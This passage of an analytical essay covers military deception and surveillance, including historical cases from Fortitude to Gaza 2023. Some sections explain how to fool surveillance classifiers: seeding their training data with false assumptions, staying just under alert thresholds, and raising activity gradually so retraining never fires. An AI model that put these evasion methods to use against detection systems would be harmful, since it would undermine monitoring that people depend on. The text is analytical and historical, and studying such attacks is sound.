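A feedback channel lets a deceiver learn whether the deception is believed. Daniel and Herbig identify feedback as a key element of success. For example, suppose the neighbour gains 10 units if it attacks a defender who believes the false story, and loses 10 if the defender has seen through it. It thinks the story has a 60% chance of working. Attacking without finding out is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it can find out beforehand and call off the attack when the story has failed, the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Feedback also lets the deceiver repair a story before it fails. Britain had this advantage with the Double-Cross System, its network of German agents under British control, because it could read German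 messages about what those agents reported.

Without feedback, a deceiver may not know whether anyone has seen the planted signs. *Deception In The 21st Century* notes that many American deceptions in the Pacific during the Second World War failed because Japan lacked the reconnaissance to notice them. Today's observers have plenty of sensors, but they can miss planted signs among all the information they collect.

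A defender can also fake the feedback, for example by sending brigades north in daylight and bringing them back at night. The deceiver then has to do intelligence analysis too, and judge whether the defender controls the channel the deceiver is reading.

### When the audience is a model

A deceiver can exploit several parts of a model much as it would exploit a person's convictions. The frequencies in the model's training data act as prior beliefs, its weights determine which observables count as indicators, and its threshold determines how much evidence triggers an alert. People supply much of this. In *Operations in deception*, an opinion article on The Forge, an Australian defence ministry website, Simpson (2020) points out that nobody has real data on future wars, so designers must train such systems partly on simulations. Those simulations contain the designers' assumptions about the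 enemy. Magruder's principle therefore still applies, since a state can reinforce those assumptions for years before a war and let the other side train its models on them.

A deceiver could learn how a model behaves by stealing its design, buying a similar commercial product, or varying what it shows and watching how the other side responds. A firm that publishes its detections, as the Chinese company MizarVision does with American forces, lets the forces it watches see what it has detected. Simpson suggests testing tactics on a simulated copy of the enemy's system. This would differ from deceiving people, because a planner can test a thousand variations on a copy of a classifier but can't do so on the opposing general. However, the copy has to resemble the enemy's system, and the general still reads that system's output.

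In Simpson's example, Australia discovers that the enemy's software counts Australian transport flights per day and treats a sudden rise as preparation for an attack. Australia could then keep its flights just below the level that triggers an alert. Simpson thinks a system like this might be easier to exploit than a human once the other side knows how it works. That is plausible for a system that scores a fixed list of features, but he doesn't test the claim.

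Once the observer knows which of its past detections were fakes, engineers can retrain the software with them as labelled examples, and a trick that worked last month may stop working. Retraining is much faster than changing a general staff's beliefs, and Simpson accepts that it will make any initial advantage from poisoned data short-lived. But the observer must first find out which detections were fakes, perhaps by examining the wreckage, and a state that needs only one surprise loses little if the software recognises the trick the next day.

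Constant retraining can also let a target hide a buildup by making it gradual. Suppose software raises an alert when a day's flights exceed the average of the previous 30 days by 25%. A jump from 100 flights to 200 triggers an alert at once. If the neighbour instead increases its flights by 1% a day, each day's total is never more than about 16% above the recent average, and the neighbour reaches 200 flights a day after 70 days without triggering an alert. The engineers could prevent this by also comparing each day with the same date a year earlier, but this would cause more false alarms when flying increases for innocent reasons.

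### Choosing a threshold that targets will respond to

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models classification as a game between a classifier's designer and the people it classifies. The designer first publishes a rule. Each person then decides whether to spend effort or money changing his features to get a better result. The designer wants the result to match what the person was before any change.

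The model's examples are school admissions and spam, but it also fits a watchlist. Suppose software scores each person for suspicious indicators, and that real threats score above 10 and harmless people below 10. The obvious rule is to flag everyone above 10. In the model, a person gains 2 units from being classed as harmless instead of dangerous. If removing one point of indicators means losing 1 unit, a threat who scores 11.5 loses 1.5 units getting down to 10 and comes out 0.5 ahead. A threat who scores 13 would lose 3 units, so he doesn't bother. Every threat less than 2 points over the line therefore avoids being flagged, and the rule catches only the most conspicuous ones.

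The designer can anticipate this and make the rule perfectly accurate by flagging everyone above 8. A threat who scores 11.5 would now have to lower his score by 3.5, which isn't worth it to him, so he doesn't change it and the software flags him. A harmless person who scores 9 lowers her score by 1 to reach 8, and the software clears her.

But that accuracy burdens harmless people. Suppose 200 of them have scores spread evenly between 8 and 10. They spend an average of 1 each to look more harmless, perhaps by avoiding an encrypted app or cancelling a trip. The designer's payoff counts only correct classifications, so it leaves this spending out. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), which has a similar example with a pass mark that moves from 50 to 52, defines a separate measure of the burden on those who truly qualify. The model also assumes that everyone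 knows the rule and responds sensibly. If 50 of the 200 don't, the software flags them. If the lower threshold also catches five more real threats, there are ten false alarms for each additional threat caught.

The neat solution depends on threats and harmless people valuing a clean result equally. An attacker probably values it far more. Suppose it is worth 6 to him and still 2 to everyone else. To stop attackers who score just over 10 from getting below the threshold, the designer must lower it to 4. Harmless people will lower their scores by less than 2 to get there, so the software flags all those who score between 6 and 10. No threshold now separates the groups, which is the problem of costly signals again.

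Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule if costs are "separable", which roughly means that each state has a value and moving to a higher-valued one costs the difference. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), which lets people want different results, calls this requirement strong and somewhat unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues also show that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if, as most computer scientists believe, P does not equal NP. Armies don't have simple costs. For example, once a brigade has gone silent on the radio, hiding its vehicles may become easier because nobody is looking for them.

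They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function based on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing his message. For example, a spammer who removes the link to his malware defeats the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one, even when the cost function was somewhat wrong and spammers did only a little gaming. The researchers used real spam but modelled the gaming themselves.

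Intelligence services don't publish their rules, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the results. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate a secret rule from whatever data they can get. Keeping a watchlist's rule secret could hurt the wrong people, because a hostile state can study the results and lower its score by a few extra points to be safe, while an ordinary traveller doesn't know that she scores 9.

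Designers also may not know how difficult or expensive it is for targets to change what they show. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer announces a new rule each round and learns from the responses. The method aims to do nearly as well over time as the best fixed rule. This suits spam filtering, because spam arrives every day, but a state planning one surprise attack won't provide repeated rounds to learn from.

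### Deceiving an analyst who expects deception

In the cyber-security part of his paper, Pareschi describes three ways an adversary can exploit an analyst's reasoning. In mimicry, the adversary copies another group's habits so that the analyst blames that group. In obfuscation, it behaves so that no explanation fits well, and the analyst keeps waiting for better evidence. In misdirection by overcommitment, it applies Magruder's principle by identifying a wrong conclusion the analyst is already likely to reach and supplying the missing evidence. Pareschi considers misdirection the most consequential because the analyst acts confidently on a conclusion the adversary built for that purpose.

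His worked example is an invented break-in. The intruders enter through a software update, lie dormant for about 90 days, and copy data out during routine backups. The system scores three explanations: criminals at 0.832, state spies at 0.812, and state spies imitating criminals at 0.799. All three pass the threshold of 0.75, but an explanation must also lead any incompatible rival by 0.10, so the system selects none.

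That margin protects against misdirection but makes obfuscation easier. An adversary who wants the analyst to do nothing only has to keep the scores within 0.10 of each other. One who wants criminals blamed has to widen the criminals' lead from 0.02 to 0.10, which a forged ransom note might do. Pareschi concedes that no method can fully neutralise an adversary who is modelling the method.

### Whether AI helps finders or hiders

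Many soldiers and strategists have expected better sensors and software to end concealment. Around the turn of the century, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that US commanders would soon see everything of military significance in a combat zone. Some evidence from the war in Ukraine supports this expectation. *At the Other Side of the Hill* (Garnier and Néron-Bancel, 2024) describes a Russian battalion that tried to cross the Donets river in May 2022. A Ukrainian drone had already identified the site, and artillery destroyed more than 70 armoured vehicles. Almost 500 soldiers were lost.

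Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception*, argue that AI could help hiders at least as much as finders. They imagine "fog of war machines", automated planners that would combine decoys, fake signals and carefully placed real equipment to make a battlefield unreadable. Their main argument is that a hider can collect as much data on its own forces as it likes and use it to design fakes, while a finder has to learn from noisy and partly false observations. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil those by mixing fakes into its real radio traffic. They add that fusing many sources to track many targets is an unsolved problem, and that a deceiver can exploit the approximations in current methods.

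They had no such machine to test. The argument is also stronger for some kinds of data than for others. Generative software has improved greatly since 2019 and can write a thousand convincing posts or radio messages, but it can't add anything to a picture that the enemy's own satellite takes. To fool the satellite, somebody has to build an object with the right shape, heat and radar reflection and drive it to a field. AI can help design that object, and armies around Ukraine and Iran have used many decoys, but each one still needs materials and a crew.

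Garnier and Néron-Bancel think technology will make it harder for armies to hide where things are and easier to hide what they intend. They also expect this balance to shift with investment and to differ between land, sea and air. Their view fits the evidence better than the claim that either finders or hiders have the general advantage. The drone over the Donets found a crossing site, and the purpose of the bridges was clear without a theory of Russian intentions.

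Geist and Blumenthal also worry that if hiders gained the advantage, states could no longer judge how strong their rivals were. A state that knew it couldn't see what its enemy was hiding would likely feel insecure, even if the enemy had no plans to attack.

### What limits a deceiver

Daniel and Herbig found that deceptions nearly always benefit those who attempt them, despite everything that can go wrong. But historians are more likely to hear of a deception that worked than of one that nobody noticed, so deception probably succeeds less often than this finding suggests.

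Deception puts many commanders off because every soldier who inflates a dummy tank is unavailable to fight. Geist and Blumenthal also note that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Coordination is even harder, because a fake brigade needs vehicles, radio traffic, supply lorries and tracks in the mud, and everyone who controls these has to follow the same plan. Daniel and Herbig list diplomats, civil servants, businessmen and reporters among those who have taken part in large deceptions. Simpson expects deception of AI systems to need close coordination between cyber units and the rest of the armed forces.

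Adding participants also makes a leak more likely. If each person who knows the plan has a 0.5% chance of giving it away, a secret shared by 20 people has about a 10% chance of leaking, and one shared by 200 has a 63% chance. A leak doesn't always ruin the plan, because the observer may mistake a genuine leak for planted information.

An army preparing to attack has to take some steps it can't hide, but it can leave its capability in view and lie about its intent. Before invading the Soviet Union in 1941, Germany could not conceal the troops massing on the border, so it presented them as part of an exercise linked to an invasion of Britain. A country that has to move field hospitals forward can likewise announce a medical exercise. It would have more trouble explaining why it also moved blood, which keeps for only about six weeks and is of little use in an exercise without casualties.

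## Cases from before machine learning

After a war ends or a government falls, historians can sometimes compare what an observer believed with what was true. They can do this for four cases between 1944 and 1998, though much better for some than for others. The German, American and Soviet observers relied on spies, sensors and satellites, and in two of the cases on early computers. In the Soviet case, the system collected signs of an attack that nobody was preparing, even without planted data.

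### The Double-Cross System and Fortitude

Germany tried to learn about the coming Allied invasion of France through air reconnaissance, intercepted radio traffic and spies in Britain. MI5, the British security service, had caught the spies, and those who agreed to change sides kept reporting to Germany under MI5's supervision. The Twenty Committee approved what they sent. Masterman (1972), who chaired the committee, claims in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that through these agents "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

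Britain could also read German messages to check how its double agents were doing. According to HistoryNet, the radio contacts of an early double agent, codenamed Snow, revealed the frequencies, times and message headings that German military intelligence, the Abwehr, used. This helped British code breakers pick out the Abwehr's other traffic, and by April 1940 they were starting to read it. The Eisenhower Foundation (2025) says decrypted messages later gave the British constant feedback on whether the Germans believed the agents. According to The Cipher Brief, the messages also showed that MI5 had missed no German spies in Britain, so no honest report from a spy there could contradict the false ones.

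MI5 had cruder tests as well. Masterman considered the Germans' payments to an agent a rough but very good guide to how much they valued him. The Germans' questions also gave clues to what they knew. They asked for no details about the artificial harbours the Allies were building for the invasion, which suggested they knew little or nothing about the harbours.

By the spring of 1944, the Allies couldn't hide that they would land somewhere between Cherbourg and Dunkirk. Their deception plan, Operation Fortitude, aimed to make the Germans expect the attack later than it would come, and in the Pas de Calais, at the eastern end of that coast. After the Normandy landing, the plan aimed to make them think a heavier one would follow in the Pas de Calais. The Pas de Calais offered the shortest crossing from England, and many German commanders already expected an attack there, so the plan followed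 Magruder's principle by reinforcing an existing belief.

The planners assumed that German staff officers would ignore gossip about where the Allies meant to land and infer the location from the positions of Allied units. So the agents mostly sent details of units, headquarters and assembly areas. These described a First United States Army Group in southeast England, which was partly real and partly imaginary. Radio operators sent messages between divisions that didn't exist, and dummy landing craft sat on the coast. An earlier attempt to invent seven to ten divisions had stalled in 1943 because Britain couldn't spare enough radio operators, and the committee doubted that the agents' reports would be enough without radio traffic.

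Much of what the agents reported was true. When real divisions reached France, the Germans could confirm from prisoners that the agents had described those divisions correctly, which made the agents' reports of imaginary divisions still in England more believable. One agent, Treasure, helped the deception by reporting that she had seen hardly any troop movements in the southwest, where much of the real invasion force was waiting.

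On 9 June, three days after the landings, the agent Garbo sent a long report claiming that Britain had held 75 divisions on the day of the invasion, when the true number was about 50. He pointed out that no unit from the army group in the southeast was fighting in Normandy, and concluded that the landing there was a diversion. Two German armoured divisions then moved towards the Pas de Calais. By Masterman's count, about seven divisions that the Allies had expected to go to Normandy stayed in the Pas de Calais area for a fortnight.

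There is very good evidence that the Germans believed in the imaginary army. Allied troops in Italy captured a German map of British forces as of 15 May 1944 that included the invented formations. The Germans had drawn it for their own use, so they had no reason to include anything they didn't believe. They also went on trusting agents who had misled them. In May 1944, the agent Bronx telegraphed her bank in Lisbon to ask for £50 for her dentist, which was code for a landing in the Bay of Biscay. No such landing took place, but in March 1945 the Germans asked her to use a similar code to warn them of the next invasion.

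The agents' effect on German troop movements is harder to judge. Masterman thought it pointless to ask whether the agents supported the fake radio traffic or the other way round. He also cites newspaper reports that Alfred Jodl, a senior German general, said 15 divisions had stayed in the Pas de Calais both to meet a landing and to protect the launch sites for V-weapons, Germany's flying bombs and rockets. Germany would have wanted to protect those sites even without Garbo.

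Masterman wrote his account as an internal report in the summer of 1945, working from British documents before anyone had sorted through the German ones. He was describing his own work, and later wanted it published partly to restore confidence in the secret services. But he admits that the system came close to failing. Early in May 1944, the British learned that the Germans had lured an Abwehr officer codenamed Artist out of Portugal and taken him to Germany. Artist had been helping the British and knew enough to expose several of their agents. If he had talked in time, the Germans could have recognized the agents' messages as deception and worked out from them that the target was Normandy.

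Another danger was a man in Portugal or Spain, codenamed Ostro, who sold the Germans reports from invented agents in England. The Twenty Committee feared that he might guess the right beach, and it tried to get rid of him but failed.

### Igloo White

From late 1967 until the end of 1972, the US Air Force ran a surveillance network over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths through southern Laos that carried North Vietnamese troops and supplies to South Vietnam. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* describes sensors dropped along the trail by aircraft, other aircraft that relayed the sensors' signals, and a surveillance centre that received them. The centre was in Thailand and used IBM computers. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that the network, together with its associated bombs and aircraft modifications, cost about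 $2 billion to set up and roughly $200 million a year to run.

The sensors reacted to sound or ground vibration. Aircraft dropped them in strings along a road, often eight to a string, so that a convoy set them off one after another. The centre used the timing to estimate the convoy's speed. For example, if the first and last sensors were 2 kilometres apart and went off 6 minutes apart, the trucks were moving at 20 kilometres an hour and would reach a bend 5 kilometres further on in 15 minutes. Aircraft could then bomb the bend at that time, using radio navigation to find it in the dark. General William McBride, a former commander of the unit that ran the centre, watched it at work in the dry season of 1970–71 and judged that it was locating traffic with a delay of less than five minutes.

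The North Vietnamese general Dinh Duc Thieu said that his side could tell a sensor drop from a bombing run because the plane came in less steeply and what it released seemed to take longer to reach the ground. Once they knew roughly where a sensor had landed, they could look for it and destroy it, or avoid it.

They may also have deceived it, "perhaps by simply playing a recording of truck noises", as Nalty writes. The "perhaps" is justified, because his note for this passage cites three books by journalists and no operational records from either side. The method is plausible, since a recording could well set off a microphone in a bush. But to imitate a convoy, somebody would have had to play recordings near one sensor after another at the right intervals, and the recordings wouldn't have set off the seismic sensors, which detected ground vibration. Popular histories also describe buckets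 of urine hung in trees to attract bombs, but Nalty's closing assessment of the campaign doesn't mention them.

The evidence for denial (hiding activity) is much stronger than the evidence for deception (planting false information). The North Vietnamese hid roads under vines and potted plants, built bypasses around the strings of sensors, and sent convoys out in the early evening, after the day aircraft had left and before the night aircraft arrived. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst who investigated in 1972, concluded that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about.

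The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons, including more than 19,000 in 1970–71. But North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. Damaged trucks could return to the road and be counted again, so these figures don't quite contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile. In the dry season of 1969–70, reconnaissance aircraft started flying out at dawn to photograph places where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks they confirmed only 7 of 103 claims, but the Air Force didn't lower its count. Nalty gives several possible reasons why so few claims were confirmed: the crews' coordinates may have been wrong, bad weather sometimes delayed the flights by a day, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks into the jungle.

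The dispute reached senior Air Force officers. General Alton Slay, who had run operations for the Seventh Air Force, said of bombing a predicted point, "I don't think that anyone can prove that we killed a single truck". Whoever was right, the Air Force had good data on where it had dropped bombs but not on what they had hit. The North Vietnamese didn't have to plant anything to make the count of destroyed trucks too high, though they made it harder to correct by removing the wrecks.

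In March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, and Congress asked why such an expensive sensor network hadn't given warning. Colonel Sheridan Moran, an Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee that the sensors had recorded unusual traffic in Laos and just north of the border. He conceded that the size and frequency of the convoys hadn't revealed that North Vietnam was switching from infiltration to open invasion. Sturdevant thought instead that much of the equipment had come by roads that nobody was monitoring. Both may be right, but monitoring those roads would have solved only the problem Sturdevant described, because a truck full of shells produces the same seismic signal whether the shells are for a raid or an invasion.

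### RYaN

In 1981 the Soviet Union began what the Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* calls the biggest peacetime intelligence operation in its history. The operation, called RYaN from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was meant to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike. The KGB ran it with help from the Stasi, the East German security service. According to Unredacted (2014), the KGB received funding for 300 new posts to monitor signs of an attack that the West had never contemplated.

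A computer model did part of the work. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a declassified US report by a board that advised the president on intelligence. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* explains that Soviet specialists created the model in 1979 to assess the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. According to the US report, quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the model used "over 40,000 weighted elements" and Soviet leaders were highly dependent on it during the war scare of the early 1980s.

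Nobody had observed a state preparing a nuclear first strike, so the designers based the weights on their own ideas of how such a war would start. The large number of elements may have made the result look more objective than it was.

The model also relied on human reports. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they didn't believe an attack was coming.

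This can make an indicator almost worthless. Suppose, for illustration, that Moscow puts the chance that an attack is coming at 1 in 10,000. It watches for a sign such as lights burning late in a defence ministry, and thinks an officer will report it with probability 0.8 if an attack is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. Five such reports, treated as independent, would raise the chance of an attack to about 77%. But if officers know what Moscow wants, they might send the report with probability 0.9 before an attack and 0.6 in ordinary times. Five reports should then raise the chance to less than 0.1%. Analysts who accepted the 77% figure would be making the same mistake as those who trusted ten calm radio messages from a hostile neighbour, except that here their own side has made the reports unreliable. Searching the reports for forgeries wouldn't help, since the lights may really have been on.

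In November 1983, NATO staffs practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took it. Unredacted finds hints in Stasi notes that some officials involved in the RYaN programme worried about a lack of "clear-headedness about the entire RYaN complex", and infers that the programme increased the danger of war.

The surviving documents show more about how RYaN was supposed to work than about how it affected Soviet decisions. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, present 233 pages of translated Stasi files, including Wolf (1984), *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, in which the Stasi's deputy minister recorded consultations about a new system for detecting war preparations early. The files are first-hand, but they record what the KGB chose to tell a junior partner.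 The evidence on the computer model comes from American sources, and the claim that officers sent reports they didn't believe rests heavily on Gordievsky's account.

### India's nuclear tests

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and the United States did not expect the tests. *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise* (Gertz, 1998) quotes an official close to the CIA as saying, "We had zero warning."

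In 1995, American satellites had photographed preparations for a test at the same site. Washington protested, and India didn't go ahead. But the protest in effect gave India feedback, because India learned from it what the Americans could see and which observables they treated as indicators. According to Clark (2021), Indian planners used what they had learned to design an elaborate deception.

Satellites follow predictable orbits, so India could work out when one would be overhead. An Indian expert named Rao told The Week (2018) that analysts look for signs of something unusual, so the work had to be secret, with as little activity at the site as possible. Later Indian accounts say crews worked mainly at night and each morning put their machines back where satellites had last photographed them. If those accounts are right, the American pictures were accurate but were taken when India had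 arranged for the site to be quiet.

Satellite images could still have given the United States early warning if anyone had analysed them in time, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reports that recent pictures had shown nothing unusual at the range, so none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert the night the first clear signs appeared.

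Some observers blame Indian deception for the surprise, and others blame American inattention. Jeffrey Richelson of the National Security Archive blamed both, DNA India reports. The two were connected, because nobody was on alert after earlier pictures showed a quiet site. India's concealment could succeed by making a close look seem unnecessary, even if it would not have survived one. Software that ranks images by how much they differ from earlier ones could likewise rank pictures of such a site too low to get a close look.

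India's intentions were also partly public. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had come to power in March, had said during the campaign that it would give India nuclear weapons. American officials seem to have dismissed this as campaign rhetoric. When a reporter asked about the failure, Phyllis Oakley, who led the State Department's intelligence bureau, said "We were all wrong" rather than blaming the satellites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*.

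This case has the thinnest public record of the four on what the target did. Much of it comes from press reports in the following weeks, often with anonymous sources, and from the recollections of Indians who took part. Both sides also had a reason to exaggerate the deception. Indian scientists could take credit for outwitting the CIA, and American officials could blame a cunning opponent, which was less embarrassing than having left the pictures unexamined.

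### Why history can't supply a success rate

Archives can show how a deception worked, why somebody tried it and what happened afterwards. The British files contain the plan for an imaginary army group, and the captured German map shows that the Germans believed the army group was real. But a collection of such cases can't show how often deception succeeds, because historians don't hear about all the attempts.

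Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions and 40 succeed. Historians find out about 20 of the successes. Most of the 60 failures leave no trace because the enemy never noticed the false signs or ignored them, so historians find out about only 10. The success rate among the known cases would then be 20 in 30, or 67%, while the true rate is 40%.

The bias can also go the other way. A deception that works perfectly may never come to light, because the victim doesn't know about it and the deceiver wants to reuse the method. If historians learned of only 5 of the 40 successes, the rate in their records would be 33%, which is too low. Masterman complained that the secret services' failures attract publicity while their successes stay unknown, and his own committee's work remained secret for more than 25 years. Nobody knows how many deceptions of either kind are missing from the records, so nobody can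 correct the rate.

This also limits how much history can help an analyst today. To decide how far to trust a channel, she needs a rough idea of how likely the target is to control it. The Germans' experience with Garbo shows what can happen when a channel is controlled, but she can't estimate that probability by counting famous cases.

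## Gaza before 7 October 2023

Israel watched Gaza with far more technology than the observers in those earlier cases had, but Hamas still surprised it. On 7 October 2023, roughly 5,000 fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that had ruled Gaza since 2007, and its ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad stormed across the border. In *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, Benson (2026) reports that around 1,200 people were killed and 252 abducted.

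Within days of the attack, Israeli officials said that Hamas had planted false messages for them to read. But Israel also had a copy of the attack plan, and its soldiers had warned that Hamas was rehearsing it.

### What Israel collected, and what software did with it

Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, ran human sources in Gaza. Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, intercepted communications. Young conscripts along the border, most of them women, monitored camera and sensor feeds. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study for an American defence research institute, describes a six-metre-high concrete wall that cost $1.5 billion and carried movement sensors and remote-controlled machine guns. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* also lists drones,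 satellites and surveillance balloons, and says that all of Gaza's communications passed through Israel.

Some of this surveillance was automated. The wall's sensors detected movement, and Reuters' *Hamas assault on Israel shows surprise still possible in AI era* (2023) mentions drones that used face recognition software. New Lines refers to algorithms that sorted raw surveillance data before analysts saw it, but doesn't explain how they worked. None of these accounts describes a program that estimated whether Hamas meant to attack.

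Officials made much grander claims for the technology. In May 2023, Eyal Zamir, then director general of the Defence Ministry, said Israel was about to become an AI "superpower" and was using AI to streamline analysis and decisions. On 27 September, ten days before the attack, officials took the chair of NATO's military committee to the Gaza border to show him their AI and surveillance. Reuters took these events as a sign of overconfidence. They may have been, but officials were also promoting Israel's defence industry, so their claims are poor evidence of what analysts relied on.

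Most of the intelligence Israel collected on Hamas concerned its capabilities. According to Hanauer and Connell, Israel knew a lot about Hamas's bases, tunnels and launch sites, which helped it choose targets to bomb. Israel couldn't tell from this what Hamas's leaders planned to do, or when.

### What Israel had stopped collecting

In 2021, Unit 8200 cut the number of people working on Gaza and stopped collecting intelligence there overnight and at weekends. Hamas attacked at about half past six on a Saturday morning.

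About a year before the attack, the unit also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios because it considered this a "waste of effort", according to JNS's *IDF stopped monitoring Hamas handheld radios, among other intel failures*, which relays a New York Times investigation. Soldiers later found the same kind of radio on dead attackers. The Times suggested that listening in might have helped the head of Shin Bet recognise, a few hours before the attack, that he wasn't seeing another exercise. That depends on what Hamas said over the radios that night, when nobody in Israel was monitoring them.

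In December 2021, the Israeli army closed the unit that read Arabic social media and state media. Hamas had shown some of its ideas in public, including in a television series with scenes that closely resembled the later attack. Israel also moved its intelligence effort from Hamas's fighters to Hamas's rockets after the group fired 4,300 of them in 11 days in 2021. Hanauer and Connell say this left three people in the army's Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces.

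Each of these cuts made Israel more dependent on its remaining channels, including any that Hamas controlled. Unlike Germany in 1944, Israel still had honest sources that could contradict a false one, but it had stopped using some of them.

### The reported deception

Four unnamed senior Israeli officials made the claim about planted messages to the New York Times in the week after the attack. Business Insider's *Hamas duped Israel into thinking it wasn't planning an attack* (2023) relays their account: militants who knew Israel was monitoring their private channels said there that they weren't preparing to strike, and Israeli intelligence believed them. Having four sources adds some weight to the claim, but they spoke before anyone had investigated, and the account doesn't quote or date any message. They also had a reason to blame a cunning opponent, as did the American officials whom India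 surprised in 1998.

Some of those messages may have been sincere. Hanauer and Connell say that only a few senior leaders knew the plan, and that they passed orders in person, by courier or over wired phone lines. Most members of Hamas could therefore have said in good faith that no war was coming. An analyst reading their messages would have drawn the same wrong conclusion because of the leaders' secrecy (denial) rather than deception.

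The evidence for double agents is weaker. Israel Hayom's *Hamas claims double agents deceived Shin Bet before Oct. 7 attack* reports that a senior official in Hamas's military wing claimed double agents had fed Shin Bet false information on the eve of the attack to make Gaza look normal. An Israeli think tank published his claim in May 2025. Two other Hamas officials had said in an interview that Hamas arrested 45 Israeli agents after an assassination in 2017. One of them added that Hamas learned from the arrests how Israeli intelligence worked, then used double agents against it. Israel Hayom reports no Israeli confirmation. Even if false, the claim would help Hamas by giving Shin Bet a reason to distrust its genuine sources.

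Hamas has offered more evidence for an earlier operation. In a documentary broadcast in December 2019, it said it had controlled one of Shin Bet's agents between 2016 and 2018, and it played a recorded conversation with his Israeli handler. According to New Lines, Shin Bet had asked the agent to sabotage rockets, and Hamas produced evidence that it had since fired those rockets at Israel. This account comes from Hamas, so the details deserve some doubt. If it is broadly true, Hamas could run a double agent by 2018 and Israel had known this since 2019, but that isn't evidence that Hamas ran one in 2023.

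Hamas stayed out of several rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most recently in May 2023. Hanauer and Connell cite a press report that Hamas gave Israel intelligence on Islamic Jihad, its ally, during that round to look like a partner Israel could work with. Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, summarises an army investigation published in February 2025. The investigation found that Hamas publicly sought a ceasefire while secretly preparing its attack, and that it considered itself 85% ready by the end of 2022.

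That finding makes the restraint look like part of a plan to reassure Israel, and some of it probably was. But a movement that intends to attack later has good reason to save its fighters and rockets, even if this has no effect on how others see it. Zitun also reports that the pandemic delayed Hamas's plan for two years because Hamas had to divert resources to public health. That delay also reassured Israel, though nobody had intended it to.

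Israel saw Hamas train within sight of the border on replicas of Israeli villages and a model of an Israeli tank. When drills are frequent, each one is weaker evidence of a coming attack, as the earlier example of the neighbouring army showed. Hamas couldn't have carried out such a complicated attack without practice, so it got this benefit whether or not it meant to.

The border protests are a more likely case of deliberate deception. Hanauer and Connell say Hamas encouraged them so that crowds near the fence would seem normal, and the army's investigation found that Hamas revived them as a deception in the month before the attack. The investigation also found that the last 24 hours before the attack were completely quiet and that intelligence staff didn't flag this as suspicious. Both findings look more convincing in hindsight than they are. If noisy protests and total quiet can each count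 as a trick, an analyst at the time couldn't have used either to tell that an attack was coming.

### The warnings Israel had

Israel had obtained a 40-page Hamas attack plan, which its army code-named Jericho Wall. Under the plan, Hamas would attack on a sabbath or a Jewish holiday, use drones to knock out cameras and communications, and then storm villages and bases. The real attack followed it almost exactly. Hanauer and Connell say Israel acquired the plan more than a year before the attack, and that intelligence officers briefed senior commanders on it in May 2022. Zitun says it reached Israeli intelligence in 2018. Israel may have obtained more than one version.

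Senior officers dismissed the plan as an aspiration. This wasn't an absurd reading, because armed groups and armies write many plans that they never use. But nobody then told analysts to look for signs that Hamas was putting this one into practice. If analysts had been given a list of such signs, the replica villages and the drone flights along the fence would have looked like steps in a known plan rather than unrelated oddities.

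In July 2023, a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200, whom press reports call V, wrote that battalions of Hamas's elite force were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize villages across the border. She called the drills "preparation for the real thing", and several colleagues agreed. She wrote again a few days before the attack, with a biblical warning that the sword was coming.

A senior intelligence officer called V's scenario "completely imaginary" and said they had to separate what Hamas did for the purpose of "posing" from what was realistic. His alertness to deception didn't protect him, because he doubted the true evidence of a threat and apparently didn't doubt the calm.

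The soldiers at the border reported people approaching the fence with maps and digging holes. At first it happened once or twice a week, then daily, then almost constantly. Their superiors told them on one occasion that the people were farmers, and a senior commander threatened one soldier with a court martial if she kept talking about it. (Many of these soldiers died or became hostages on 7 October.)

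Shin Bet also had a human source in Gaza who said Hamas would attack in the week after Yom Kippur, which fell in late September. The prediction was only days too early. Shin Bet's managers thought the source credible, but they assumed they would receive more intelligence if an attack was close, and didn't pass the report up. Military intelligence had an official devil's advocate, whose job was to challenge accepted views. He warned several times in late September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation.

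The true warnings are easy to identify in hindsight. Some Israeli reports say the army raised its readiness before Passover that spring, that Hamas noticed and called off a planned attack, and that the army then treated the episode as a false alarm. If they are right, a correct warning made the next one less credible.

### The night of 6 October

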